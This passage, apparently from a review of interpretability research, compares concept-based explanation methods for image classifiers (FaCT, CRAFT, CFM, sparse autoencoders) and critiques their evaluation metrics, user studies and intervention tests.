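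Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also report that, for the last block of ResNet-50, FaCT's concepts are more consistent than those of CRAFT and CRP. They plot the distributions without giving averages, so the size of the gap is hard to state. FaCT's advantage over CRP is expected, since CRP's concepts are single channels. The comparison with CRAFT is less certain because the subtraction limits CRAFT to a lower maximum score.

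### Is it the concept or the heatmap?

Each method in this comparison produced its own heatmaps. FaCT's had the same resolution as the image, while CRAFT's were stretched from 7-by-7 grids from a conventional ResNet-50. A blurred heatmap can lower a concept's score even when the concept is good.

Suppose two pictures contain the same helmet on unrelated backgrounds, and DINOv2 gives the helmet and the two backgrounds perpendicular vectors of length one. If a map puts a share a of its attribution on the helmet and the rest on the background, the cosine between the two pictures is

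a² / (a² + (1 − a)²)

For the same concept, a sharp map with 80% on the helmet gives 0.94, while a blurred one with 40% gives 0.31. Blurring could also help a concept, for instance if a map for a small dent in a car door spread over the whole car and the cars looked alike. Rerunning the test with stretched maps for FaCT would show how much of its lead comes from the maps.

A faithful map can also lower the score. If a helmet detector also relies on the handlebars below, a faithful map shows both and would look less consistent than a map that showed only the helmet. The C²-score therefore can't replace a test of faithfulness.

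### DINOv2's idea of similarity

The score also depends on how DINOv2 measures similarity. It might place the yellow of a school bus far from the yellow of a warbler because one belongs to a vehicle and the other to a bird, and a "yellow" concept would then look inconsistent. The CLIP feature for "three" would probably score low too. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues say that the limits of DINOv2 across different kinds of concept are an open question.

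Aniraj and colleagues found that DINOv2's features for one part of a bird contain information about the other parts. This creates the opposite risk, that a concept marking the head in one picture and the wing in the next might look fairly consistent if both birds belong to the same species.

Methods that use related features could have an unfair advantage. CFM's smoothing step learned from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, which patches belong together. Wittenmayer and colleagues removed this step and changed other parts of the design, with the following results:

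| Version of CFM (trained on ImageNet) | Locality | Consistency with labelled parts | C²-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 12 concepts per patch | 43.4 | 15.4 | 0.561 |
| No smoothing | 43.2 | 11.8 | 0.442 |
| 6 concepts per patch | 39.9 | 16.0 | 0.570 |
| 128 concepts per patch | 50.2 | 13.1 | 0.550 |
| Older sparsity penalty (L1) | 48.0 | 2.8 | 0.315 |

Removing the smoothing lowered the C²-score by about a fifth and consistency with the human labels by a similar proportion, so the smoothing evidently improves more than agreement with DINOv2.

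The other rows also support the C²-score, which ranks all five versions in the same order as consistency with labelled parts does. Locality would have led to the wrong choice. It rises with the number of active concepts, because there are more candidates for the best match, and it ranks the L1 version above the default even though the L1 version's concepts rarely stay with one part.

The two kinds of measure don't always give the same result. When Wittenmayer and colleagues added heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation to MSAE, an earlier autoencoder for CLIP that describes whole pictures, it did about as well as CFM on the C²-score but worse on locality and consistency with labelled parts.

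Scores from different papers also aren't comparable. CFM had a C²-score of 0.465 when trained on 12 million images from the web instead of ImageNet. The test images come from ImageNet, so training on ImageNet helps.

### What 38 people made of FaCT's concepts

DINOv2 similarity only approximates what a reader would understand, so Parchami-Araghi and colleagues asked 38 volunteers to rate concepts from 1 to 5 for how interpretable and consistent they were. The concepts were chosen at random from FaCT's DenseNet-121, 100 from an early layer and 100 from a late one. The volunteers also rated 60 raw B-cos channels, half early and half late.

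For each concept, participants saw the ten pictures that activated it most. For FaCT's concepts, some participants also saw the attribution maps, but nobody saw the same concept both with and without them. Each of the ten groups received 46 of the 460 questions.

At both depths, people rated FaCT's concepts far more interpretable than the channels. The maps helped most with early concepts that were hard to interpret without them (an average rating of 2.5 or less), raising their ratings by about 0.5 points. A few gained much more, such as an upward curve (2.5 points) and a background (3.0 points). This makes sense because ten photographs that share a small curve may have nothing else in common, so without a map a person wouldn't know where to look.

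The average gain is probably a little too high. With 38 people in ten groups, only about four people rated each version of a concept, so some concepts will have scored low without maps by chance. A second group would have rated those concepts higher even without maps. This can't easily explain why early concepts gained more than late ones, since the same cutoff applied to both. Asking a second group to rate the low-scoring concepts without maps would show how much of the half-point gain comes from the maps.

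Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also used the volunteers' ratings to check the C²-score. For each person, they compared the ranking of the late concepts by rating with the ranking by C²-score. The rank correlation was positive for all 38 people, above 0.4 (which the researchers call moderate) for 33, and above 0.7 (which they call strong) for 20.

That is good agreement for a measure that uses no human labels, though each person rated only about 20 late items. The check also leaves out early concepts, where DINOv2's bias towards objects over colours and curves would be most likely to cause errors.

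The study compares FaCT only with raw channels. Its participants didn't rate ProtoPNet's patches, CRAFT's concepts or any other part-based or class-specific explanation, so we can't conclude that people understand unrestricted concepts better than restricted ones. CRAFT's concepts could well do better than FaCT's in such a test, because a basketball fan would recognise most of what 16 basketball concepts show.

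A rating also measures whether a concept seems clear, not whether it helps. When Fel and colleagues had people predict a classifier's decisions, CRAFT's explanations helped with huskies and wolves but not with foxes. FaCT has not been tested this way, and its exact contributions are a good reason to do so.

### A larger crowd

Wittenmayer and colleagues ran a bigger study of CFM with paid online workers. Five workers rated the consistency of each of 908 concepts, using the five pictures that activated it most and maps of where it was active. The workers rated more than half of the concepts mostly or completely consistent, and more than 80% of the answers were at least "somewhat consistent".

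The questions also included 92 fake concepts, each made of pictures and regions from unrelated entries. The analysis excluded anyone who rated a fake above 3, which left 152 people. This is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but it guarantees that the remaining ratings of the fakes are low, so they can't serve as an independent baseline. The study shows that people find many of CFM's concepts coherent, but without a rival method for comparison, it can't show whether they would have found another method's concepts equally coherent.

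Common, general concepts had slightly lower ratings than rare, specific ones. A concept for "vehicle" covers more varied pictures than one for "alloy wheels", so five examples make it look less consistent.

CFM also names its concepts, which its design makes unusually difficult. It trains the autoencoder in nested groups. The first few entries learn to reconstruct the features on their own and later entries add detail, so a late entry may contain only what the earlier ones left out. The direction for "baked potato", taken alone, was closest to the word "Inspiron", a brand of laptop, and a reader would have had little chance of understanding it. It got the right name once Wittenmayer and colleagues added the direction of its parent concept, "potatoes".

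CFM treats one concept as the parent of a more specific one if it is nearly always active on the patches where the more specific one is active. A language model judged 1,000 of these pairs. It labeled both concepts coherent in 727 pairs and found a clear parent and child in 376. In 300 of those 376, it agreed with CFM about which concept was the parent. The headline accuracy of 79.8% is 300 out of 376, so it excludes the other 624 pairs.

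### Do concepts respond when the picture changes?

The pictures that activate an entry can mislead people if two properties usually occur together. For example, an entry for spotted breasts and an entry for thrushes might have the same top pictures. Editing a picture so that only the spots change would distinguish the two entries.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used an image generator to change one attribute in photographs of birds, for example from a solid breast pattern to a spotted one, and to remove single objects from everyday scenes. People then checked the edits and discarded failures.

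Before using the edited pictures, they match the dictionary entries to human labels from the original datasets. For each picture, they compare whether an entry is active with whether an annotator recorded the attribute. They measure the match with the F1 score, which is high if the entry is active in most of the pictures with the attribute and few without it.

An attribute may be split between several entries, so the method can combine up to three and count the group as active if any of them is. Suppose ten pictures show spotted breasts. One entry is active in five of them and nowhere else, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. A second entry is active in four of the other five and nowhere else. The group is then active in nine of the ten, which raises the score to 0.95.

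Combining entries this way suits a concept that the dictionary has split by species or viewpoint, but not Klotz and colleagues' example of a "striped belly" split into one entry for stripes and one for bellies. A bird with a striped wing would activate that group too. Detecting a striped belly would require both entries to be active.

The second score, TAPAScore, comes from the edited pictures. It adds the net share of pairs in which the group for the added attribute switches on to the net share in which the group for the removed attribute switches off. If these shares were 60% and 50%, the score would be 1.1 out of a maximum of 2. For scenes with an object removed, only the second share exists, so the maximum is 1.

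Klotz and colleagues tested several measures on trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. Without training, TAPAScore fell to nearly zero and the match with human labels fell clearly, but a popular "monosemanticity" score hardly changed on either dataset.

The same problem may affect the C²-score, because it also measures how similar the pictures that activate an entry are, as the monosemanticity score does. The C²-score adds heatmaps and subtracts a random value, which should help, but that value comes from random maps, not from an untrained dictionary. An untrained entry might still select pictures that resemble one another, so a control like the partly random autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues would be useful here too.

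As the dictionaries of TopK autoencoders on birds grew, the match with human labels improved up to 2,048 entries, but TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. More entries evidently made it easier to find a combination that agreed with the labels without responding to the attribute itself. On everyday scenes, matching scores didn't predict TAPAScore at all. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

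This can't be applied directly to FaCT's much larger dictionaries. Klotz and colleagues describe each image with one vector and train on much smaller datasets, while FaCT describes every position in an image and has to cover 1,000 classes. Their test also relies on annotated attributes, and annotators of the same bird dataset often disagree with its class-level labels. The test can't assess unlabelled concepts, which brings back the problem with grass and helmets.

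### Changing the feature instead

The reverse experiment is to change a feature inside the network and look at the effect. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, turn the altered features back into a picture, so it needs no labels. They take the patches where a feature is most active and change each patch vector h to

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

where z is the feature's activation there and w is its direction. Setting γ to 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the feature, and 2 doubles it. A separately trained decoder then draws the picture that corresponds to the new vectors. In one example, two features are active on nearly the same birds and in the same places, but altering one changes whether a pattern is present and altering the other changes how dense it is. No heatmap could have separated them.

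To measure whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues gave a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature. The model then had to say which of two similar new pictures activated the feature more, where guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for features of DINOv3:

| Evidence | Birds (NABirds) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Text description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Most activating pictures | 66.3% | 74.7% |
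| The same, plus altered pictures | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Most and least activating pictures | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of picture | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Altered pictures helped a little with birds and did slight harm on ImageNet. Adding pictures in which the feature was barely active helped much more and took almost no extra effort. In the FaCT and CFM studies, people saw only the most activating pictures, so those studies may underestimate how well people could understand the concepts. This is only a guess, because the judge here was a language model, not a person.

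Gu and colleagues also excluded features with more than 20% of their activation on the background, so their selection favoured objects. And the decoder has learned what birds usually look like, so it may draw changes that the feature alone doesn't require.

Wittenmayer and colleagues tested a more practical intervention with CFM. They connected it to a language model that writes captions, and tried to remove an object from the caption by switching off concepts with relevant names. This succeeded for 76.9% of trains, compared with 6.2% when they instead removed the direction of the word itself. For forks, switching off concepts succeeded only 24% of the time, while removing the word's direction succeeded 61.9% of the time. On average, switching off concepts had a success rate 5 percentage points higher. The names are therefore often good enough to act on, but a user can't rely on any particular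 one.

### Do faithful explanations have to be harder to understand?

*UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to control faithfulness and understandability separately. Its method explains a scene classifier with a simple linear model that uses 16 named concepts, such as "bed" and "pillow". The user chooses whether the explanation should reproduce the classifier's full output or only its top answer, and whether the concepts appear as unrestricted numbers, probabilities or yes-or-no answers.

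They measure faithfulness as the distance between the explanation's output and the classifier's, so lower is better. When the goal was to reproduce the full output, the distances were:

| How the concepts appear | Indoor or outdoor | 16 types of scene | 20 detailed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted numbers | 0.93 | 1.26 | 2.20 |
| Yes or no | 4.20 | 2.95 | 4.12 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that making an explanation more understandable makes it less faithful, but the pattern doesn't always hold. For indoor and outdoor scenes, probabilities gave a distance of 6.79, which was worse than the result for yes-or-no answers, even though probabilities carry more information.

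The experiment also changes both the form of the concept values and their source. The unrestricted numbers come from the classifier's own features, but the yes-or-no answers come from human annotators. If the network failed to detect a bed, the yes-or-no explanation would still include it. Some of the loss in faithfulness may come from replacing what the network detected with what a person saw. Leakage could also explain some of the closer match that unrestricted numbers give. The table uses "understandable" by definition, without a test on readers.

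FaCT's contributions add up exactly whether or not anyone understands the concepts, so it doesn't have this trade-off in the same form. Showing people the exact maps also made early concepts easier to understand. CFM lost little accuracy by using concepts. It reached 78.9% on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for a linear classifier on CLIP's own features, and did slightly better than that classifier on a dataset of places.

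Another trade-off is between covering everything the model uses and having only clear concepts. In CFM, a larger dictionary raised classification accuracy but lowered the C²-score, and in the tests by Klotz and colleagues, larger dictionaries often responded less well to edited pictures. Volunteers also gave some of FaCT's concepts low ratings. Leaving those concepts out would make an explanation easier to read, but the contributions would no longer add up to the logit.

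Parchami-Araghi and colleagues don't know whether a model without such concepts could perform as well, but they could at least measure how much of a typical logit comes from concepts that people rated below 3. Readers could safely ignore these concepts if they supplied 5% of the logit, but at 40%, much of the explanation would mean nothing to them, even though it would be exact.
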